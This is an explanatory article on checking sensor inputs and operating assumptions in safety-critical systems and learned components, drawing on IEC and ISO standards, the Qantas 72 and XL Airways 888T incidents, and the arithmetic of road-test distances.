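# Validating inputs and operating assumptions for learned components in safety-critical systems

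## What does it mean to validate an input or an operating assumption?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as a railway signal, gas burner, medical device or car brake. Most of these now contain software. Before engineers put such a system into service, they argue that it is safe. Their argument assumes that the software will receive sound data and that the world will be roughly as the analysts expected, neither of which the software controls. Validating an input means checking that the data is sound, and validating an operating assumption means checking that the world is roughly as expected. Engineers developed most of their methods for both when people still wrote every rule that the software followed. Some newer components learn their behaviour from data instead, and it is not obvious how many of the old methods still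 work for them.

### One control loop and two questions

Most of these systems share a structure that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes for autonomous machines. A sensor measures something in the world, a component selects an action, and an actuator (a valve, a brake, a motor) carries it out. The action changes the world, and the sensor measures it again.

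The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives a small example in its overview of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. To keep a pressure vessel from rupturing, a valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. The sensor is a pressure gauge, and the component is a controller that compares the gauge's reading with 2.6 bar.

Suppose the gauge is clogged and shows 2.1 bar when the true pressure is 2.7. The controller works as designed, and the vessel bursts. Preventing this failure requires checking whether the reading is correct. Now suppose the gauge is accurate, but someone has filled the vessel with a different chemical, whose pressure rises so fast that 2 seconds is too long. The vessel bursts even though every reading was correct. Checking the gauge would not have helped, because the missing check was whether the component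 had been shown to be safe in this situation. Someone calculated the 2-second figure from a belief about how fast the pressure can rise, which appears nowhere in the controller's code. That belief is an operating assumption, meaning a statement about the world, the users or the rest of the system that must be true for the safety argument to hold.

"Validation" also has an older meaning in this field, usually paired with "verification". The National Academies define verification as establishing that engineers built the system correctly, so that its components meet their specifications, and validation as establishing that they built the right system, one fit for its safety purpose. Both happen mainly before release, whereas an input is checked every time the sensor delivers a value. Operating assumptions involve both meanings of validation. A validation team shows that the system is safe under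 certain conditions, and afterwards a person or another part of the system has to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

### Hazard, risk and integrity level

The basic vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reprints it. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the pressurised vessel. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so something safe can still carry some risk. A safe state is one in which the hazard no longer poses an intolerable risk, which for the vessel means an open valve. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens.

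How reliable the safety function must be depends on how much risk it has to remove. IEC gives the arithmetic. If an unprotected machine would kill one person about every 10 years, and a safety function reduces the risk by a factor of 80, the expected interval becomes 80 × 10 = 800 years. The severity stays the same, since a death is still a death, and only the frequency falls. IEC 61508 sorts these factors into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

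| Level | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A factor of 80 therefore calls for SIL 1. The pressure valve needs a factor of 150, which is SIL 2, so it may fail to open about once in every 150 times the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Carmakers use a related scale of automotive safety integrity levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The level determines the requirements and safety measures they must apply.

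These numbers are based on safety integrity, which is the probability that the system performs its safety function "under all the stated conditions" and within a stated time. A SIL 2 rating gives no assurance outside those conditions, as with the SIL 2 valve on the vessel that held the wrong chemical.

Failures are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures arise from wear and degradation, and engineers can estimate their rates and how many of them built-in checks will catch. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a software error or a wrong number in a requirement, and only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation removes it. IEC cites a study by the British Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and in machinery. Investigators traced 44% of them, about 15 incidents,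 primarily to the specification, and another 21% to design, implementation, installation or commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore in the system before it went into operation. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact percentages, but the ranking matters here because the largest source of failures was the specification, which a learned component lacks.

### A broken wire and a low sun

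In a car that brakes automatically when its camera sees a pedestrian, a broken wire between the camera and the computer is a fault. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's copy of the automotive vocabulary, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". Engineers know how to make the system detect the lost signal, switch the function off and warn the driver. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of the standard ISO 26262, gives a similar example in which the system treats a difference of 5 °C or more between the readings of two temperature sensors as a fault and goes into a safe state.

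The next day the wire is intact, and the car drives west at sunset. The sun shines straight into the lens and washes out the image, so the computer fails to detect a pedestrian. The system is not good enough for that street at that hour, but a mechanic would find nothing to repair, because the camera performs as specified and the software contains no error.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) distinguishes functional safety, which ISO 26262 covers, from the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO 21448 covers. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, and they look for faults that make it deviate. Engineers who apply ISO 21448 assume that faults have been dealt with and ask whether the intended function is itself safe. They look for functional insufficiencies, which can be gaps in the specification (it omits an unusual road sign) or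 limits of performance (the sensor cannot see far enough). An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. For example, if a camera tolerates glare poorly, low sun can cause the component to miss a pedestrian and the car to fail to brake. This leads to harm if the pedestrian is in the road and the driver does not react in time. An insufficiency can also make a system act when it shouldn't. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

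ISO acknowledges that one could call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault, but it separates the two because their remedies differ. A workshop can replace a wire, while glare requires a different sensor, a restriction on when the function may operate, or much more testing. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a sensor blocked by ice, another case ISO mentions, is undamaged but may provide as little data as a disconnected one.

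The division between the two standards also does not match the two questions about the loop. The broken wire and the low sun both make the reading wrong, but only the broken wire is a fault. The wrong chemical did not affect the reading, but it put the system in a situation where it should not operate. Checks on readings therefore have to catch more than faults, and a system can pass all of them and still be in such a situation.

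ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising a highway assistant or turning on a highway function in a city. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which have a separate standard.

### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. ISO allows these to be spatial, temporal, environmental or intrinsic to the system, such as its speed or computing capacity. On the usual scale of driving automation, systems from level 1 (driver assistance) to level 4 (no driver needed within the ODD) have a limited ODD, while level 5, the highest, has none of these limits. The National Academies give the example of a level 4 system that may drive only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. It could use satellite positioning to confirm that it is on a freeway, and a camera to measure the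 light and detect fog or rain. But if its fog detection is imperfect, the system will sometimes make errors in determining whether conditions are within its ODD.

An ODD is only a partial answer to the second question. A low sun over a dry freeway satisfies all three conditions in that example. New kinds of vehicles and objects also keep appearing inside the domain in what the National Academies call open worlds. A system has usually been shown to be safe under fewer conditions than it was meant for.

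### Why a learned component has no complete specification

The pressure controller's specification fits on one line. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written rules. To make a pedestrian detector, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program until its output matches the boxes. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. According to the National Academies, the specification of such a component is its set of training examples, which "will always be incomplete" because no one can collect every camera image together with every possible laser scan.

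A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. A training set of a billion pictures would include almost none of them. Most of the possible pictures are meaningless speckle that no camera would record, which reduces the number that matter, but nobody has a formula that separates the speckle from the rest.

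Engineers rely on smoothness, meaning that if a new input lies between two training examples, the output should lie between their two outputs. The National Academies point out that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this. The safety argument therefore includes an assumption about how the component works internally, as well as assumptions about roads and weather.

Writing the specification afterwards and checking the finished component against it would require someone to state, in terms of pixels, what it means for a picture to contain a car. Mathematical proofs exist for narrower properties, for example that no change to the pixels below a certain size will alter the answer. These proofs cover restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so verification relies on testing. A test needs an oracle, a source of information about whether the system passed.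 The valve's oracle is the line in the specification, while the detector's is the person who labelled the test picture, who may have put the box in the wrong place or forgotten it.

Good test results can also mislead. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, they will also show bears in snow, and the system will score well.

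Omissions are harder for a reviewer to find in training data than in a specification for ordinary software, although those specifications are often bad too, as the 34 incidents show. A reviewer can read one line about a valve and ask what happens if the gauge shows a negative pressure, but no reviewer can look through ten million pictures and notice that none shows an overturned lorry. Engineers can reduce this difference, though not remove it, by specifying a catalogue of scenarios for the learned component, an error rate for each, and the ways in which the training pictures must vary.

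The difficulty also varies. Where a known scientific relationship links a component's inputs to its outputs, ISO/IEC expect that a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional safety requirements. They regard this as hard to demonstrate where no such science exists, as is presumably the case for the appearance of pedestrians. If the component continues to learn after release, its behaviour also moves away from what the testers examined.

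The same problem arises for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model, a learned component that reads and produces text, reads data, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Its inputs are messages or database records instead of sensor readings, and it acts through commands that edit a file or send a payment instead of through physical actuators. For an agent that reads a plant's maintenance log and may postpone inspections, validating an input means asking whether the entry "valve tested on 3 May" is true and who wrote it. Validating an operating assumption means asking whether anyone has shown that the agent decides well when half the valves are overdue. False inputs can be harder to detect than in a physical system, because a false log entry can look exactly like a true one, whereas a gauge reading of 900 bar on a small vessel is obviously wrong. ISO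 21448 leaves deliberate deception to security specialists, but strangers may write some of what an agent reads, so validating its inputs must also cover deception.

### The main documents

Most of the methods and terms in this field come from five documents. The newest for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI.

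| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety in road vehicles: hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | SOTIF in road vehicles: hazards from functional insufficiencies, with no fault present |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles, chiefly learned ones: both malfunctions and insufficiencies |
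| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General guidance, for any industry, on AI in safety functions and on conventional safety functions around AI |

The general standard, IEC 61508, is the furthest behind. Its second edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers AI software according to its technology class, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 defines by how far existing standards can demonstrate the software's safety. The draft applies the new edition to class I software directly and to class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware on which the software runs.

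The automotive documents go further, but they apply to equipment in production road vehicles, so an agent that edits maintenance records is outside their scope. Even for cars, ISO considers detailed requirements for AI impossible at present because the applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 instead offers principles that each manufacturer has to use to build a safety argument for its own project.

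## How do engineers check that a sensor reading can be trusted?

Engineers use plausibility checks, which compare a sensor reading with something else, such as a fixed limit, an earlier reading, a calculated value or a second sensor. The controller on a pressure vessel, for example, can only check its gauge this way because it has no access to the true pressure. Each check catches some faults and misses others, so most systems run several at once.

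### Checks on a single signal

A range check rejects values that a working sensor would not produce. Many industrial gauges report zero pressure as a current of 4 milliamps and full scale as 20. A broken wire carries no current, so the controller can tell a broken wire from an empty vessel. But a clogged gauge that shows 2.1 bar passes the check, because 2.1 bar is an ordinary pressure.

A rate-of-change check rejects jumps that are faster than the physics allows. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar per second, a reading that goes from 2.1 to 3.5 bar in a tenth of a second points to an electrical problem. The check misses slow drift. The limit is also an operating assumption. In the vessel with the wrong chemical, the pressure does rise faster than 0.2 bar per second, so the check would reject correct readings. Nobody gets hurt if the controller then opens the valve, but the vessel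 bursts if it keeps using the last reading it accepted.

A stuck-value check flags a reading that has stopped changing. Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so a gauge that repeats the same number to the last digit for a minute has probably frozen. A working gauge on a very steady process can also look frozen, so engineers have to make the check wait long enough to avoid false alarms. The check can miss a clogged gauge, because noise from the gauge's electronics can keep the reading fluctuating.

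Many sensors send their readings as digital messages, which need checks of their own. The sender numbers the messages so that the receiver can tell when one is lost, repeated or out of order. The sender also adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the bits of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so roughly one randomly garbled message in 65,536 passes the check. The receiver also uses a timeout, treating the signal as lost if no valid message arrives within, say, 100 milliseconds. None of these checks can detect a reading that was already wrong when it was sent, such as the clogged gauge's 2.1 bar.

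### Checks against a model or another sensor

Another option is to calculate what the reading ought to be. Airbus offers a back-up airspeed estimate for its airliners, based mainly on the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), the aircraft's weight, its configuration and its load factor, which is the lift divided by the weight. The standard lift equation shows why this is possible:

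n·W = ½ · ρ · V² · S · C<sub>L</sub>

Here n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density, V the speed and S the wing area. The lift coefficient C<sub>L</sub> depends on the angle of attack and the flap position. If everything except V is known, a computer can solve the equation for V and compare the result with the measured speed. A large difference means that something is wrong, but the error could be in the speed sensor, the angle sensor or the weight someone typed in before take-off.

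A second sensor of the same kind catches the clogged gauge, since one shows 2.1 bar and the other 2.7. Two sensors still do not reveal which of them is wrong. On the vessel this hardly matters, because the controller can open the valve whenever they disagree. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of an open valve, so designers often fit three sensors and have the computer vote. (The original flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX acted on one angle-of-attack sensor, without even a comparison between two.)

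For a yes-or-no signal, the computer usually takes a two-out-of-three vote among the sensors. For numbers, it can take the median, the middle value of the three. If the readings are 2.1, 2.7 and 2.7 bar, the median is 2.7, and the bad gauge has no effect even before anyone identifies it. The vote fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way, because they outvote the correct one.

### Coverage and time limits

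Engineers rate the checks on a component by their diagnostic coverage, which is the rate of dangerous failures the checks detect divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it can stop the safety function from working. For example, a pressure gauge that reads too low is a dangerous failure because it can keep a relief valve shut until the vessel bursts. A gauge that reads too high is not, because it only opens the valve unnecessarily.

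Part 5 of ISO 26262, on hardware, defines three classes of coverage. The last column below applies them to a gauge with 10<sup>-5</sup> dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years.

| Class | Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Medium | 90% | 1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| High | 99% | 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |

For sensors, the same part rates a range check as low, a check against a physical relationship as medium, and a comparison between redundant sensors as high. These ratings apply to random hardware failures, and their accuracy depends on how completely the analysts have listed the ways the hardware can fail. A failure mode missing from the list is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it cannot lower the score.

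Checks must also detect faults early enough to prevent harm. ISO 26262 defines a fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a harmful event if no safety mechanism reacts. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. Suppose the pressure can climb from normal to bursting in 20 seconds and the valve takes 2 seconds to open. That leaves 18 seconds for detection, so a stuck-value check that waits for a minute is too slow. Shortening the wait produces more false alarms.

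### Why a third sensor helps less than expected

A hypothetical system takes a two-out-of-three vote among three sensors. Each sensor fails dangerously at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, and any failed sensors are detected and repaired every 10 hours.

Each sensor has a probability of 10<sup>-5</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>-4</sup> of failing in 10 hours. If failures are independent, the probability that a particular pair fails in that time is 10<sup>-4</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup> = 10<sup>-8</sup>. Three sensors form three pairs, so the probability that any pair fails is about 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per 10 hours. This averages 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, or one defeated vote in about 330 million hours.

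Now suppose that 2% of the failures have a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as a bad batch or a maintenance mistake. Engineers call this share the beta factor. Common-cause failures then occur at a rate of 0.02 × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, nearly 70 times as often as independent double failures. The three-sensor system therefore fails about 50 times less often than a single sensor, compared with more than 3,000 times less often if all failures were independent.

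Checking the sensors every hour instead of every 10 hours would cut the independent part to 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour but would not change the common-cause part. With hourly checks, the two parts would be equal only if the beta factor fell to 0.003%. Engineers can reduce the common-cause part by making the sensors less alike, for instance by using different designs, mounting them in different places and having different people service them on different days. The 2% is the weak point of the calculation, because common-cause failures are too rare to give engineers much data.

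### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The movement threw most of the people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reconstructs the cause in detail.

The aircraft had three units that supplied flight data, including the angle of attack. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they receive a high value. One unit had begun to send brief false spikes of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3, probably because it attached one quantity's value to another's label. The computers received these spikes marked as valid. The unit's built-in tests covered almost every problem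 its makers had foreseen, but not this one.

Twenty-five times a second, the computers compared the three angles of attack with their median, and they rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if its value was too far off for more than 1 second. For most quantities, they also used the median to steer. For the angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change. The designers chose this to avoid a common-cause error. Sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, so both could be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, which would make the median wrong too. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

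The hold lasted slightly longer than the 1-second rejection test, so the computers rejected any lasting error before they returned to live values. But when the hold ended, they used one live sample without applying the rate limit or comparing it with the median again.

| Values sent to the computers and marked as valid | Result |
|---|---|
| A lasting jump from unit 1 or 2 | Hold, then rejection of that unit |
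| A slow runaway from unit 1 or 2 | A small error at first, then hold and rejection |
| One short spike | Hold, then back to normal |
| Two short spikes from one unit, the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began | The second spike goes into the average |
| Similar errors from two units at once | Rejection of the correct unit |

The fourth row shows what happened. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, and two protective functions responded by moving the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees because the other two units were working normally. Averaging also weakened a range check that would have switched off one of the two protective functions if its input had exceeded 30 degrees, since 26 was below that limit.

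At cruising height, the same function also had no safety delay and acted on high values at once. Below 500 feet, it waited for 2 seconds of high values before acting, and the 1-second test would have rejected any spike that lasted that long.

Redundant computers did not help because they used the same algorithm. Separate teams had written the software for each computer's two channels, but both had worked from the same specification. When the first computer detected a mismatch between its channels and handed over control, others took over, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again. The software had worked as specified, so the failure was systematic.

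Airbus's checks were still very good by the usual measure. ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours and judged this rate acceptable under the certification rules for an event of such severity. ATSB (2011), a separate record of the safety issue, reports that Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it. The remaining case, in the last row of the table, is two units with similar errors, which Airbus had identified during development and considered "extremely improbable".

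### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Seven weeks later, on 27 November 2008, two angle-of-attack sensors failed together on a different Airbus model, an A320 that XL Airways Germany was returning to its owner, Air New Zealand. Seven people were flying it from Perpignan, in the south of France, to check its systems. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two investigators at the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes what followed.

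Water had entered two of the three sensors and frozen during the cruise. According to the BEA's findings, which Albright reproduces on his aviation website, the sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal angles for cruising flight. During the approach, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to show that the automatic protection would prevent a stall. The true angle rose, but the two frozen sensors still showed the cruise angle and the protection never acted. The third sensor, which was working, set off the stall warning. The crew lost control while trying to recover, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing everyone on board.

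The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for this kind of test and improvised it at around 3,000 feet, although the manual for Airbus's own test crews called for about 14,000. They also left the tail trimmed fully nose-up when they applied full power.

The two frozen values would have passed most of the checks described above because they were in range, did not jump, and differed by only 0.4 degrees. A comparison with a physical model detected the error. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned, and the gap between the two results triggered a cockpit message to check the weight. The crew did not notice the message, and even if they had, they would have needed some thought to trace a doubtful weight to a frozen sensor.

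The accident could have happened without the computers rejecting the correct sensor. In this family of aircraft, they calculate with sensors 1 and 2 as long as neither has been rejected, according to the German accident investigation bureau's *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015). The report covers a 2014 incident in which they did reject a correct sensor. Two sensors on an A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The angle at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft speeds up, and when it dropped below 4.5 degrees, the computers pushed the nose down although the wing was far from stalling. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the descent began, one set of computers rejected the third sensor's unit because it disagreed with the other two.

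The pilots levelled off by pulling on the stick, and had to keep pulling for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the third unit, which was the only correct one. The crew did so, and nothing changed. The technicians then worked out from the transmitted values that the other two units had probably frozen. The crew switched off one of those, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

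One directive for these aircraft, published by the US Department of Transportation, requires flight computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Another addresses the cause of the blockages by requiring airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors, after two blocked ones set off the protection on an A321.

A shared cause can produce errors that don't match. On an A320 near Perth in 2015, blocked drain holes let water disturb all three airspeed systems, the ATSB found. The three were wrong at various times during the take-off and climb, and the aircraft's computers detected the problem and disconnected the autopilot. Higher-priority engine alerts at first displaced the on-screen alert telling the pilots to compare the three speeds.

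### The same checks on a camera

Several of these checks work unchanged when the signal goes to a learned component. A pedestrian detector's camera also sends messages, so counters, checksums and timeouts apply. A stuck-value check detects when the camera keeps sending the same image.

Checks on values are much weaker for camera images. A pixel can have any brightness from 0 to 255, so every picture passes a range check. Limiting how fast a value may change doesn't help much either, because a passing lorry can properly take a pixel from one extreme to the other. A second camera can reveal a fault in the first, but not a problem that affects both, such as glare from the evening sun. Three detectors could vote on whether there is a pedestrian in the road, but if they learned from the same pictures, they may well miss the same pedestrians. Evidence that only 2% of their failures have a common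 cause (a beta factor of 2%) would be hard to get.

Diagnostic coverage counts only hardware failures, so a camera with 99% coverage can still deliver a washed-out picture every clear evening, on time and in an uncorrupted message. Checks on the hardware, message and timing establish that the detector received what the camera recorded, but not that it can interpret the picture. For that, engineers need tests before release and monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs.

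## How are hazard assumptions found and tested before release?

Before testing a system, engineers must decide which hazards to look for and how much evidence would be enough. Both decisions depend on their assumptions about roads, weather and people.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers start with the hazard analysis and risk assessment described in part 3 of ISO 26262. Analysts list the ways a function could malfunction. Automatic emergency braking, for example, could brake for no reason, brake too late or fail to brake. The analysts then combine each malfunction with the situations in which it could happen, and give each combination three ratings.

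| Rating | Question | Main classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad could the injuries be? | S1: light or moderate; S2: severe, survival likely; S3: survival uncertain, or fatal |
| Exposure | How often is the car in this situation? | E1: very rarely; E2: less than 1% of driving time; E3: 1% to 10%; E4: more than 10% |
| Controllability | How many drivers or other road users could prevent the harm? | C1: at least 99%; C2: 90% to 99%; C3: fewer than 90% |

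The sum of the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason in dense motorway traffic. If the analysts rate severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C3, the sum is 10 and the strictest level, D, applies. If they believe that 95% of the drivers behind would stop in time, controllability becomes C2 and the level falls to C. If they also believe that the car spends only 5% of its time in such traffic, the level falls to B. The analysts' beliefs about traffic and drivers can therefore lower the requirements without any change to the car.

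All three ratings are therefore operating assumptions. Severity depends on how fast people drive and who else is on the road. Exposure depends on where customers live, since snow is rare in Lisbon and lies for months in Oslo. Controllability is the hardest to judge because it requires predicting how people will react to something that has never happened to them.

A manufacturer can test that prediction by exposing randomly chosen drivers to the failure. If 29 drivers all cope, this supports the 90% figure with 95% confidence, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05. Supporting the 99% figure with the same confidence requires 299 drivers, all of whom must cope. The test is valid only if the drivers meet the failure as they would on the road, unprepared and with the same warnings and distractions.

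### From the specification to the search for weaknesses

The analysis in ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 has its own workflow for functions that work as built but may not be good enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through that workflow clause by clause, again using emergency braking as the example.

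The development team specifies the function and its design, then lists the hazardous behaviours that could result. It may drop a behaviour from the list if every hazard that follows from it is either generally controllable or harmless. Braking for no reason stays on the list because the car behind may not stop in time. The team also has to consider behaviour outside the operational design domain (ODD), since drivers may switch the function on there.

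Next, the team sets an acceptance criterion, which is the amount of remaining risk it will tolerate. ISO 21448 allows several justifications, for instance that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, no higher than that of a comparable system already on the road, or smaller than the risk the function removes. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system may brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The team can calculate the collision rate by dividing the number of such collisions in a year by the total distance all vehicles drive that year. A criterion can also be a comparison. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), ISO's draft of ISO 21448, gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that steers when it shouldn't. The team may limit the unwanted movement to what a gust of side wind would cause.

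The team then searches for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. It can work through a catalogue of conditions or use a method such as STPA, a hazard analysis based on control loops. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies a catalogue to a robot vehicle that detects obstacles with four laser scanners and brakes by itself. Because the vehicle has no backup operator, the researchers gave every hazard the worst controllability rating, C3, and so did not have to predict anyone's reactions.

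The robot brakes when an obstacle comes closer than a minimum distance:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b)

Here v is the robot's speed, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is its braking deceleration. With the team's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres.

The value of b is an assumption about the road. If wet asphalt reduced it to 3 m/s², the robot could need 57 metres, and in the worst case it would hit the obstacle at about 36 km/h. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues therefore listed heavy rain as a triggering condition and proposed that the robot detect rain and recalculate the distance. They also found that heavy snow could shorten the scanners' range so much that they detect an obstacle too late, and that heavy fog could register as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily. They varied one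 condition at a time, so this first analysis did not cover combinations such as fog over a wet road.

When the team finds an unacceptable weakness, it modifies the function. It can improve a sensor, restrict when the function may operate, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. Any change alters the specification, so the workflow restarts from the beginning. Once the team believes no more changes are needed, it plans the tests.

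### Known and unknown scenarios

The tests follow a division of all driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, summarise:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. A low sun that blinds the camera is in area 3 until somebody thinks of it or a test car encounters it. It then moves to area 2, and the team can write a test for it. If a better camera solves the problem, the scenario moves to area 1.

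For known scenarios, the team tests the sensors, the planning software and the actuators separately and then the whole vehicle. The team cannot write tests for scenarios it has not thought of, so for area 3 it has to search for new scenarios or measure how often unforeseen hazards occur.

Part of the search for hazards can be automated. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used a language model on a laptop to write scenarios for an autonomous system from its requirements and from descriptions of the system and its environment. A second model criticised each scenario, a simulator ran it, and the results guided the next batch. They report that this found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, and descriptions written by the development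 team may have the same gaps as the team's analysis.

ISO includes machine learning in the scope of this workflow, but a learned component makes triggering conditions harder to find. Engineers can work out that snow will disturb a laser scanner because they understand how light scatters. That knowledge doesn't help them find the triggering condition for a learned pedestrian detector, which may be an accidental pattern in its training images, like the snow behind the bears in the earlier example. More of the hazardous scenarios are therefore likely to start out unknown, so the team relies more on driving the car and counting what goes wrong.

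After the tests, reviewers decide whether the evidence supports a release. The manufacturer must then monitor the vehicles on the road, partly to check its estimate of the remaining risk. ISO added the monitoring clause in the 2022 edition.

### How many miles are enough?

An acceptance criterion is a rate, such as one harmful event per million miles. The team has to turn it into a validation target, a test the system can pass or fail. For road testing, the target is a distance.

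Suppose harmful events happen at an average rate of r per mile, independently of one another. The probability of getting through one mile without an event is 1 − r, and for n miles it is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. For small r, this is almost exactly e<sup>−rn</sup>. A car whose true rate is exactly at the limit r would therefore pass a test of n miles by luck with probability e<sup>−rn</sup>, and a worse car would pass less often. If the team wants a confidence of C, this probability may be at most 1 − C. Solving e<sup>−rn</sup> ≤ 1 − C for n gives:

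n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below the 2013 US traffic rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3, by 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Road testing can therefore show that a car causes few injuries long before it can show that it causes few deaths.

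If the cars do kill people during the test, the team can estimate the death rate directly, but that takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the team would have to observe 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. If the cars killed people at the same rate per mile as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Passing the test means that a car at the limit or worse would have failed with at least 95% probability, which is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe. The test also rejects many good cars. A car with half the permitted death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After a failure, the team cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because this would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass. The team could decide in advance to allow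 one death, but the required distance would then rise to about 435 million miles.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%. At that level, a system exactly at the limit would pass one time in three. By the formula, raising the confidence to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times as long, though Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6.

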